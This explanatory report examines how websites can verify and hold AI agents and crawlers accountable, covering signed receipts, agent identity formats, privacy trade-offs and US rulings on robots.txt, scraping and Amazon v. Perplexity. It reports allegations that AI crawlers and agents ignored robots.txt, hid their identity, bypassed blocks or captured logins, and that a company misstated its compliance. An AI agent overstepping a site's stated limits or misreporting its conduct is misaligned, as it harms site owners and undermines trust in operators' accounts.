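A small site should have enough computing power to run these checks. In Chowdhury's tests on one processor core, checking the operator's identity added 0.20 milliseconds to a request, and checking a payment and issuing a receipt as well brought the total to 0.65 milliseconds. The server's capacity fell from about 15,900 requests per second to between 1,400 and 3,000, which is still far more than a small lamp shop needs. These measurements leave out encryption and internet delays, and Chowdhury has not yet studied the system on real traffic. The owner would also have to install and maintain the software, which produces receipts only if operators sign their requests.

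A receipt's value depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt, and contrasts this with several existing systems in which the agent, or a program its operator controls, signs. An operator's receipt is essentially its own account, and the operator could leave out an embarrassing request. The service could invent a request, but it couldn't forge the agent's signature, so a record with both signatures protects each side against the other.

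Some facts appear only in the operator's logs, such as whether the agent had read the rule and whether the customer confirmed the order. An auditor with access could check both. But the logs may also contain customers' health questions, home addresses and every product they considered buying, so opening them to outsiders could do more harm to privacy than the original violation.

Auditors could reduce this exposure by using test accounts. An auditor uses these accounts to send an agent to 149 trial pages, then asks the operator for only those accounts' log entries, so the operator doesn't have to share any other customer's history. If the operator's system omits 2% of visits from its logs at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing visit. The method fails if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the auditor.

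**Published agent identifiers.** IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft format for an agent's public profile, which lists its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A shop that verified a signature could read the profile and compare the stated rate with its own log. The profile would also help connect signatures with robots.txt, because robots.txt uses short names such as ExampleBot, while a signature supplies a web address. But the operator writes the profile, so a stated purpose such as "search" doesn't prove that the agent keeps to it.

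### What identification costs users

A person who visits a shop without logging in can usually remain anonymous. That anonymity weakens if their agent has to carry a personal identifier. Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to a company or role rather than an individual, because a personal key would let sites track its owner.

Per-user codes such as the Hashed User ID create a similar risk, and how serious it is depends on their design. If a customer has the same code at every site, a lamp shop and a pharmacy can compare records and discover that they serve the same person. Chowdhury avoids this by giving each user a different pseudonym for each site. The shop can still recognize a returning customer's agent, but it can't match the pseudonym with the pharmacy's. The service that issues the pseudonyms knows who the user is, so the user has to trust it.

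Identification may also become compulsory in practice. Nottingham reports a concern that if signing becomes standard, every bot may have to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new bots and would favor large companies. People who use accessibility tools or an agent they built themselves could lose access to ordinary pages. Chowdhury's file lets a site leave some paths open to unsigned visitors and require signatures on others, but the site decides which paths stay open.

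Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT, a protocol meant to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. It might help a shop decide which visitors to admit. It would be less useful for proving afterwards who broke a rule, because a visitor the shop can't identify is hard to hold responsible.

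### What stays invisible from outside

Even perfect records of a visit don't cover what happens to a page after it leaves the server. Chowdhury separates what a site can enforce before sending a page from what it can audit afterwards and what it must leave to a contract. A site can refuse a request that lacks a valid signature or payment. It can later notice that an operator that declared "search" as its purpose never sends it any visitors, or that an answer reproduces a full page when the terms allowed only a short reference. But it can't see whether the operator used the page to train a model. A signed declaration doesn't help anyone detect a false promise, though it makes one easier to attribute after it is discovered.

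Hand-offs between agents are also hard to follow. A personal assistant might ask a shopping agent to find a lamp, and the shopping agent might rent a browser from a third company. The shop sees only the browser's request, much as it would have seen Diffbot and not Microsoft when Copilot opened a page. Web Bot Auth lets both the agent and the rented browser sign the same request, which proves that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature. Meunier and Major caution that this doesn't prove the agent authorized the browser to act for it, and they leave delegation to a future specification. If the assistant had told the shopping agent to ask before paying and the instruction got lost on the way, the shop's records wouldn't show where.

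Self-hosted agents are the hardest to check. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can remove the robots.txt check, identify the agent as an ordinary browser and keep no log. That person could publish a key on a personal domain to identify the agent, but has little reason to, and websites wouldn't recognize the domain anyway. Canary tests don't help much either, because testing the original software doesn't show how a modified copy behaves on someone else's computer. A trap page might still record the modified agent's visit, but it wouldn't reveal who sent the agent.

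## What American courts have made of robots.txt

No federal statute requires crawlers to obey robots.txt, so site owners have had to base their complaints on older property, copyright and contract law. Even if the lamp shop could prove that a company's crawler read its file and copied the closed pages anyway, its chance of winning would depend mostly on which claim it brought.

| Claim | What the site has to prove | How robots.txt may matter |
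|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Unwanted visits harmed its computers | It tells robots that they are unwelcome |
| Copyright infringement | Someone copied its work without permission | It may show whether the owner consented |
| Circumvention | Someone got around a technical barrier to a copyrighted work | Owners have argued that the file is such a barrier |
| Breach of contract | The visitor agreed to terms and broke them | It may show that the visitor knew of a restriction |

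American courts have rarely discussed robots.txt. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, searched a large database of American rulings for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion" and got only 17 hits, as he reports on his blog in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* Such rulings establish whether particular defendants were liable on particular facts. They can't show how often crawlers obey the file, because website owners sue only if they have noticed a violation, identified who did it and decided that the case is worth the cost.

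Many of the rulings also came early in a case, before anyone had proved much. When judges consider a motion to dismiss, they assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

### The crawler as a trespasser

Trespass to chattels is an old claim against people who interfere with someone's personal property without taking it. Urwin and Wagman describe it as largely dormant until the late 1990s, when courts began applying it to wrongful access to computers. In California, an owner who wins can recover for the lost use of the property but not for its full value.

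The best-known case about a crawler is *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*. Bidder's Edge let people search many auction sites at once, and its software searched eBay up to 100,000 times a day, according to Carroll's case summary, *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc*. eBay had licensed a few other aggregators, but its talks with Bidder's Edge failed. eBay told the company to stop, used robots.txt to turn away unauthorized robots, and blocked 169 IP addresses. Bidder's Edge continued through proxy servers, which hid where its requests came from.

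In May 2000, Judge Ronald Whyte issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, barring Bidder's Edge from using "any automated querying program without eBay's written authorization" (*eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, 2000). By eBay's estimate, the company's crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of the load on eBay's listing servers. Whyte was more concerned that other aggregators would crawl the site too if he allowed it, and that together they could slow it or bring it down.

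Bidder's Edge argued that nobody could trespass on a public website. Judge Whyte replied that eBay's servers were private property, open to the public on certain conditions, and that eBay explicitly told automated visitors they were not permitted. That notice included robots.txt, eBay's direct objections and its blocks, so the case doesn't show whether robots.txt would have been enough on its own. The companies settled in 2001, before an appeals court could rule.

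In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court made it harder to win a claim of trespass to chattels over unwanted use of a computer system. A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, even after the company told him to stop. The court held that unwanted messages are not a trespass to chattels unless they damage the computers or impair how they work. A site in California can use robots.txt to show that it objected to a crawler, but to win on this claim it also has to show such harm.

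Because trespass requires harm to the site, it is a poor fit for most shopping agents. An agent that opens a checkout page disallowed by robots.txt to buy one lamp puts a negligible load on the server. The shop would have a better chance against an operator that sent thousands of agents, provided its records showed that they had impaired the site.

### When an owner's silence counts as consent

Copying a work normally requires the owner's permission, but owners can give it through their conduct, which lawyers call an implied license. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada found that Field had granted one by the way he set up his website.

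Blake Field, a lawyer, put his writing online, waited for Google to crawl it, and sued over Google's "cached" copies, the saved versions of pages that users could open from the search results. He claimed $2.5 million, according to the law blog Madisonian. In findings quoted by Scrivener's Error (2006), the court said that Field planned to manufacture a claim and left out a "no-archive" tag that he knew would prevent the cached links.

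His robots.txt, however, explicitly allowed all robots, because he wanted search engines to list his site. Only the separate tag was missing. The case is therefore weaker support than it may seem for the idea that anyone may copy a site that has no robots.txt.

The license also wasn't essential to the result. EFF, a digital rights group, lists four independent grounds on which Google won, including fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Madisonian points out that Field knew about the tag, so the case doesn't directly address owners who don't, although some of the court's language might extend to them. This matters because many owners don't know such controls exist.

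A Pennsylvania court went further two years later. Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II* (2008) reports that Gordon Parker admitted he had deliberately published his work without a robots.txt file, and that the court considered this conclusive evidence of an implied license. But the court let part of his claim continue because he might have withdrawn his permission by suing.

In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote rejected Meltwater's argument that publishers had given it an implied license by not using robots.txt to keep its crawler out. Meltwater crawled news sites and sold its customers excerpts, including some from Associated Press stories. Cote found nothing to suggest that the publishers and Meltwater had agreed on how much it could copy. She also objected that the argument would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorized use, when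 the copier should have to show that it had permission. The companies settled that summer, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

The cases are compatible if permission depends on the owner's deliberate choice. Field and Parker knew about the controls and chose not to use them, whereas Meltwater wanted the court to infer permission merely from the absence of a block. But all three decisions came from trial courts, so they don't bind other judges.

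Newer signals may revive the argument. Once the training token is in wide use, an AI company could claim that a site has agreed to training if it admits the company's crawler and doesn't publish the token. The company could rely on *Field* if the owner knew about the token and deliberately left it out, while an owner who had never heard of it could rely on *Meltwater*. Platform defaults like Shoptet's would make the owner's choice even harder to infer.

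### A sign or a barrier

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids anyone to circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In its ordinary operation, the measure must require some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A password is one example. Site owners have argued that robots.txt is such a measure.

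One of them partly succeeded in *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding Earley* (2007). The law firm Harding Earley was defending a client that Healthcare Advocates had sued. In July 2003 its staff used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to view earlier versions of Healthcare Advocates' site. Healthcare Advocates had just added a robots.txt file, and the Archive's policy was to hide old copies of sites whose robots.txt excluded it. But the Archive's servers were malfunctioning and delivered many of the pages anyway.

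Judge Robert Kelly accepted that the robots.txt file was an access control in this situation, because the Archive, had it been working properly, would have used the file to block public access to the old pages. He warned that not every robots.txt file is an access control. The law firm still won because its staff had only requested pages and received them, which was not circumvention.

The December 15, 2025 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI is much less favorable to site owners. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and Mashable, alleged that GPTBot had scraped its sites although their robots.txt files disallowed it. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim because disregarding the files would not be circumvention, even if OpenAI had done so. In the passage that Goldman quotes, Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to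 a lawn. A crawler that ignores the file can open the pages without doing anything else.

Ziff Davis tried to save the claim by adding allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its own work, and then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025) refused to allow the amendment in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* because it would be futile. The file has no effect on a bot unless the bot's creator chooses to follow it, and he called its requests "precatory", meaning that they express a wish. It made no difference that reputable companies configure their bots to comply by default.

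Stein assumed that these allegations were true, without finding that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawler. GPTBot's good record in the log studies doesn't disprove the allegations, since it may have behaved differently on Ziff Davis's sites or in an earlier period. The rest of the litigation continues, and Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2026) records OpenAI arguing over another claim in June 2026. Ziff Davis would normally have to wait for a final judgment before it could appeal.

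Stein and Kelly reached different conclusions about robots.txt partly because different parties were applying it. The Archive's software applied the file to the law firm's requests for old pages, so the file could work as a barrier against the firm. Only GPTBot's own programming could keep it from Ziff Davis's pages. By this reasoning, a shop would have a stronger claim if its firewall enforced the robots.txt rules and a crawler disguised itself to get through.

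Two lawsuits involving SerpApi, a company that sells data scraped from Google's search results, test how courts treat a real barrier. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other challenges to stop automated visitors. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York, alleging that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard by imitating human users and that Perplexity used the tool to collect excerpts from Reddit posts.

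Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed in July 2026, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for visitors. He dismissed one claim because SearchGuard controls who can reach the content but not what they do with it afterwards. This part of the DMCA therefore doesn't give a site legal control over later use, even if its barrier works.

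Google's own suit against SerpApi concerns the same system, but Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed every claim on July 20, some of them permanently, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* gives as a main reason that Google doesn't own most of the material in its search results and had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. Engelmayer distinguished the two cases because Reddit had described its licensing agreement with Google in more detail, including a duty to protect Reddit's content.

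Google added licensing terms to its complaint in August (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed what remained of the suit on November 9 (Novaknown, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*). She did not declare the scraping lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. She gave Google until November 30 to supply the missing details about licenses and ownership, after which the case would end permanently.

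The lamp shop may have one advantage over Google because it may own the copyright in its photographs and product descriptions. A scraper that defeated a CAPTCHA protecting them might violate section 1201, while one that ignored a "Disallow" line probably would not. Section 1201 wouldn't help much at the checkout, where the shop wants to control a purchase rather than access to a copyrighted work.

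Goldman expects scrapers to cite the lawn-sign comparison outside copyright law too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court suggested that authorization under the CFAA, the federal computer-access law, depends on whether a gate is up or down. A file that controls access no better than a sign seems unlikely to count as a gate. But Stein was interpreting the wording of one section of the DMCA, so his ruling doesn't settle how robots.txt affects computer-access or trespass claims.

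### Terms that the visitor never accepted

A contract can forbid almost anything, including uses that robots.txt cannot express, but to enforce it the site must first show that the visitor agreed to it.

*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) shows how a company can become bound by a website's terms without clicking "I agree". Register.com sold domain names and ran a public database of its customers' contact details. Verio used software to search the database every day for new customers, then tried to sell them its own services. Each search result came with terms that prohibited using the data for mass marketing.

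Verio argued that it hadn't agreed to the terms, because it saw them only after receiving the data. The federal appeals court in New York thought this might excuse someone who had searched once or twice. It compared Verio to a person who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day, sees the price sign each time on the way out, and still refuses to pay. Verio had searched daily and admitted knowing the terms, so the court upheld an order against it.

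The appeals court in *Verio* did not rely on robots.txt, but a crawler that downloads the file every morning and then takes the disallowed pages is in a somewhat similar position. Its operator would find it hard to deny knowing about the restriction. The comparison is imperfect, because a "Disallow" line contains no offer that the visitor could accept. *Verio* would help a site more if its file also pointed to its terms of service, though the operator might still reply that its software reads only the standard rules.

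The dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn raised separate questions about contract and computer access. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. LinkedIn's robots.txt prohibited automated access except by approved bots such as Google's, and LinkedIn also sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, nevertheless concluded that scraping profiles open to everyone probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

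hiQ lost on contract when the case returned to the trial court. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors use false identities. LinkedIn did not have to stretch the law to show agreement, since hiQ was itself a LinkedIn user and had accepted the terms. The companies ended the case that December with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping.

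Chen reached the opposite result in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data, which collects web data for sale, had also accepted Meta's terms by opening Facebook and Instagram accounts. But Chen read those terms as governing only what people do as users of the services, so they did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that it had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of the case the next month.

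A stranger to a site may not have agreed to any of its terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold an online shopper to terms that the site had merely linked near the buttons he clicked. To bind such a visitor, a site generally has to show that the visitor knew about the terms or had clear notice of them, and then did something that signaled agreement. Both are harder to prove against a crawler's operator, who may never have looked at the site, unless the site's owner has contacted the operator directly.

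In ScrapeBench, Imperial and colleagues describe both terms of service and robots.txt as legally binding contracts. Terms of service can be a contract if the visitor has accepted them, but none of these courts treated robots.txt as one. The models in ScrapeBench fetched public pages without logging in, much as Bright Data did, so they may not have breached a contract even when they did what a site's terms forbade.

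### A company's promise to obey

In a lawsuit filed in 2025, Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping its forums to train Claude. Reddit's five claims include trespass, breach of its user agreement, and unfair competition under a California law that covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's conduct was fraudulent under that law because the company publicly claimed to honor robots.txt while ignoring the file on Reddit's site, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). This allegation doesn't depend on robots.txt having legal force, because the alleged wrong is a false statement about complying with it.

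Nobody has proved these allegations. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, and in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to the California court where it began. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her explanation that the claims concern matters such as restrictions on access, harm to servers and "affirmative misrepresentations made by Anthropic". Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) notes that parts of her order read like findings of fact, including a statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. But Thompson was working from Reddit's complaint, and her order decided only which court would hear the case.

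Some of Reddit's claims look harder to prove than others. The complaint alleges that Anthropic's bots made about 100,000 visits. Bidder's Edge may have sent eBay roughly that many in a single day, so Reddit may struggle to show that the visits impaired its servers. To win its contract claim, Reddit would have to prove that Anthropic agreed to its terms. At a hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called this "an allegation of a bargain".

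Copyright law could still defeat Reddit's claims against Anthropic, because federal law displaces, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Anthropic made this argument again in June 2026, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the two sides debated it for nearly two hours before Judge Harold Kahn on August 12. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy, but Kahn did not indicate how he would rule.

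Judges have disagreed about whether copyright law preempts similar claims. Judge Thompson found that none of Reddit's claims against Anthropic, including unjust enrichment and unfair competition, duplicated copyright. Four months later, in the SerpApi case, Judge Engelmayer held that copyright law preempted Reddit's New York claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. He saw them as mainly about unauthorized copying, whereas Thompson emphasized how Anthropic had obtained access and what it had told Reddit. The stakes are high for AI companies because fair use is a defense to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

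### What the file proves about the operator

Ignoring robots.txt has rarely been unlawful in itself. Judges and plaintiffs have found the file more useful as evidence of what someone knew or agreed to. Judge Whyte cited eBay's notice to robots, and the Nevada court considered the fact that Field's file allowed all robots. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, the file could help show whether a public statement by Anthropic was true.

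Operators have a slightly perverse incentive not to let their crawlers request robots.txt, because a request leaves a line in the server's log that can help prove the operator knew the site's rules. A site owner can remove this incentive by sending the operator a direct objection, as eBay and LinkedIn did, but only after identifying the operator.

Public promises have a similar effect. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025, so a site would now find it difficult to claim that the company misled it about whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt. The companies that promised to honor the new training token face more risk, because if one of them trained on pages marked with the token, a site could bring a claim like Reddit's based on the broken promise.

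A lawsuit can make detection more likely. During discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, a site owner may learn what server logs can't record, such as whether an operator trained on a page or why its engineers changed a crawler. But judges often postpone discovery until they have decided whether a claim is valid, and Google's case against SerpApi was on hold for this reason in November 2026. A site owner whose only complaint is that a crawler ignored robots.txt may therefore lose before seeing any of the operator's records.

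## Who is responsible when a user's agent ignores a site's refusal

In the earlier crawler cases, a company sent its own software to a site for its own purposes. When a customer sends an agent, the site could blame either the customer or the agent's operator, and each can blame the other. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a federal appeals court had to choose between them under the CFAA, the federal computer-access law. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided that the customer, rather than the operator, accesses the site.

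### A refusal that nobody could have missed

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search for products on Amazon and order them through the user's account. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store about a year before suing. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon objected before and after that release, tried to block the Assistant, and sent a cease-and-desist letter.

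Perplexity could not claim that it never saw Amazon's refusal or read it differently, as operators accused of ignoring robots.txt often can. It declined to send a user-agent string showing when its Assistant was active, which Amazon wanted so that it could recognize and block the agent. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity's position is that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

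Amazon was also shutting out assistants that identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that threatens its advertising and upselling. Amazon may well have had that motive, but a shop with no advertising could also object to an agent that conceals its identity.

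### The March injunction and *Power Ventures*

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, relying on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had voluntarily shared their Facebook login details. Facebook told the company to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorized despite the users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney extended to AI agents the principle that a platform can withdraw a third party's access whatever its users want.

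She found "strong evidence" of a violation, although she considered the question close. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on March 17, the day it was due to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

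### How the appeals court decided who was visiting

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which would make Perplexity the one entering Amazon's computers.

The panel's opinion of August 4, written by Judge Milan Smith, reached the opposite conclusion and vacated the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The opinion turned on the word "accessed". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) set out the reasoning, which went roughly as follows:

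1. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions. Only the browser, on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon.
2. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one. Receiving screenshots and returning instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
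3. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. However advanced the Assistant is, it is a tool and can't be the one who accesses.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.
5. Any remaining doubt favors Perplexity. The CFAA is also a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

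The third step doesn't lead to the fourth on its own, because even if the Assistant isn't a person, a court would still have to ask who was using it. Two parties were using it, the customer who asked for a product and the company whose servers chose each click. The first step decides between them, because only the customer's computer contacted Amazon. The law firm Ropes & Gray also reads that fact as the one that settled the case.

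The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly and also covers someone who causes access. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the browser to open Amazon's pages, but the panel said that the law still applies to the person who accesses or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because that opinion mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a trial court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data that Meta had already sent to users.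 The Assistant did more than that extension, but it also didn't connect its maker's servers to the site.

Amazon's refusal therefore did not affect the computer-access claim. A refusal helps show that access was unauthorized, but a court needs to consider authorization only if the defendant accessed the computer. *Power Ventures* still matters for an operator whose own servers access a site after the owner has told it to stay out.

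The panel was also unconvinced that Amazon needed an emergency order. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product and so make shopping worse. The judges thought that customers would blame the assistant they had chosen and that the evidence of cybersecurity risk was limited. They added that keeping the Assistant out would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

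### The limits of the ruling, and what Amazon did next

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It limited its holding to access under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the existing record. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, it said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The case had not reached trial, so the panel was predicting who was likely to win.

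The panel considered only two statutes, so Rijo (2026) overstates the result in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by describing agent traffic that "no statute" lets retailers bar.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the decision might "occupy the field" in an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

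Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the new filing as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation is unproven, but it could matter a great deal if it turns out to concern how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the panel tied its decision to the record it had.

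That same weekend, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see users' passwords or payment methods. In a message on its site, Amazon told customers that access by an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

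### Three ways to buy the same lamp

Suppose shop.example writes to an assistant's operator that agents may not use its checkout. A customer with an account at the shop sends the assistant to buy a lamp anyway. The shop's options depend on where the assistant runs and how much the customer told it.

**The agent runs in the customer's browser.** This is the arrangement in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, so in the Ninth Circuit the shop would probably lose a computer-access claim against the operator. It could sue for breach of contract only if the operator had itself agreed to the shop's terms. Wilson Sonsini also mentions tortious interference, which generally means knowingly causing someone to break a contract with another party. The shop's letter would help show that the operator knew about the terms. Proving damage would be harder, since the shop was paid full price for a lamp. A trespass claim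 has the same weakness, because one agent's visit hardly burdens a server.

The shop's claim against the customer is simpler in law but awkward to pursue. A customer who accepted terms prohibiting agents has broken them by using one. But few shops would sue a customer over an ordinary purchase, and a court would find little loss to compensate. The shop could more realistically cancel the order or close the account, though it would lose a customer. If the customer checked out as a guest, the shop would first have to show that the customer had agreed to the terms.

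The panel also wanted to protect customers from criminal liability under the CFAA, yet it named them as the ones who access the site. A shop might now argue that a customer who uses a forbidden agent is accessing its computers without authorization. That argument looks weak, because the customer is entitled to open the account and the checkout. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't violate the CFAA, and using a forbidden tool seems fairly similar. The panel's remarks about lenity also support the customer, but it didn't have to decide the question.

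**The agent runs on the operator's servers.** Some assistants, including ChatGPT Work, use a browser in the cloud. The operator's computers then contact the shop directly, and Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability there. The shop's letter would matter again, because under *Power Ventures* the customer's permission doesn't override a site's refusal. The shop's claim would be stronger for pages behind a login than for its public catalogue, since the Ninth Circuit has held that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the CFAA. A small shop might also struggle to show $5,000 in losses, a threshold that Amazon met in the trial court.

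**The agent acts with little direction.** Suppose the customer tells the agent to buy a good lamp when it finds one under forty dollars, and the agent later orders one from shop.example. The CFAA covers only intentional access, and the customer has never heard of this shop. If the operator hasn't either, it is hard to say who intended the access. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent.

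A court could treat the customer's general instruction as intention to enter any suitable shop, hold the operator responsible because its software chose the shop, or find that nobody violated the CFAA. The panel's reasoning gives only partial guidance, because the panel noted that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently of the user, and Cooley expects that greater autonomy might change the result. A machine-readable refusal could be useful evidence here, because the operator could less easily claim ignorance if its logs showed that the agent had read the shop's rule before ordering. Whether a program's reading counts as the company's knowledge is also an open question.

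When someone builds and runs their own agent at home, there is no dispute about how to divide responsibility, because the customer is also the operator. The shop only has to identify that person.

### Why civil liberties groups welcomed the decision

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Northern California branch and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity. Their concern extends beyond shopping. The Knight Institute explains that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, many of which rely on users volunteering access to their own accounts. If a platform could make using such a tool a computer crime by objecting to it, the platform could stop investigations of its own conduct. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the institute, called the ruling "a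 win for user control".

This is a good argument against using a criminal law, and it applies to a researcher's extension as much as to Comet. It is less persuasive as an argument that shops should have no say over agents. A user who sends an agent to place an order is asking the shop to enter into a transaction, unlike someone who collects and studies the advertisements Facebook already shows them, and shops ordinarily have some freedom to set the conditions of sale.

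Kieran McCarthy, who writes about scraping law, called the March injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* he objected that the court had ignored what was new about the case, that the agent acts as the user's delegate. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, was pleased that the appeals court had addressed this and applied the rule of lenity, which he thinks courts tend to forget in CFAA cases. But he noted that the appeals court had distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, and that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

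### The ticket software that lost

Eric Goldman, who hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, added comments more doubtful about where the decision leads. He compares it with two older disputes over who performs an act that a machine carries out. In one, the *Cablevision* copyright case, a company stored television recordings on its own equipment, but the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That reasoning fits the Perplexity ruling quite well.

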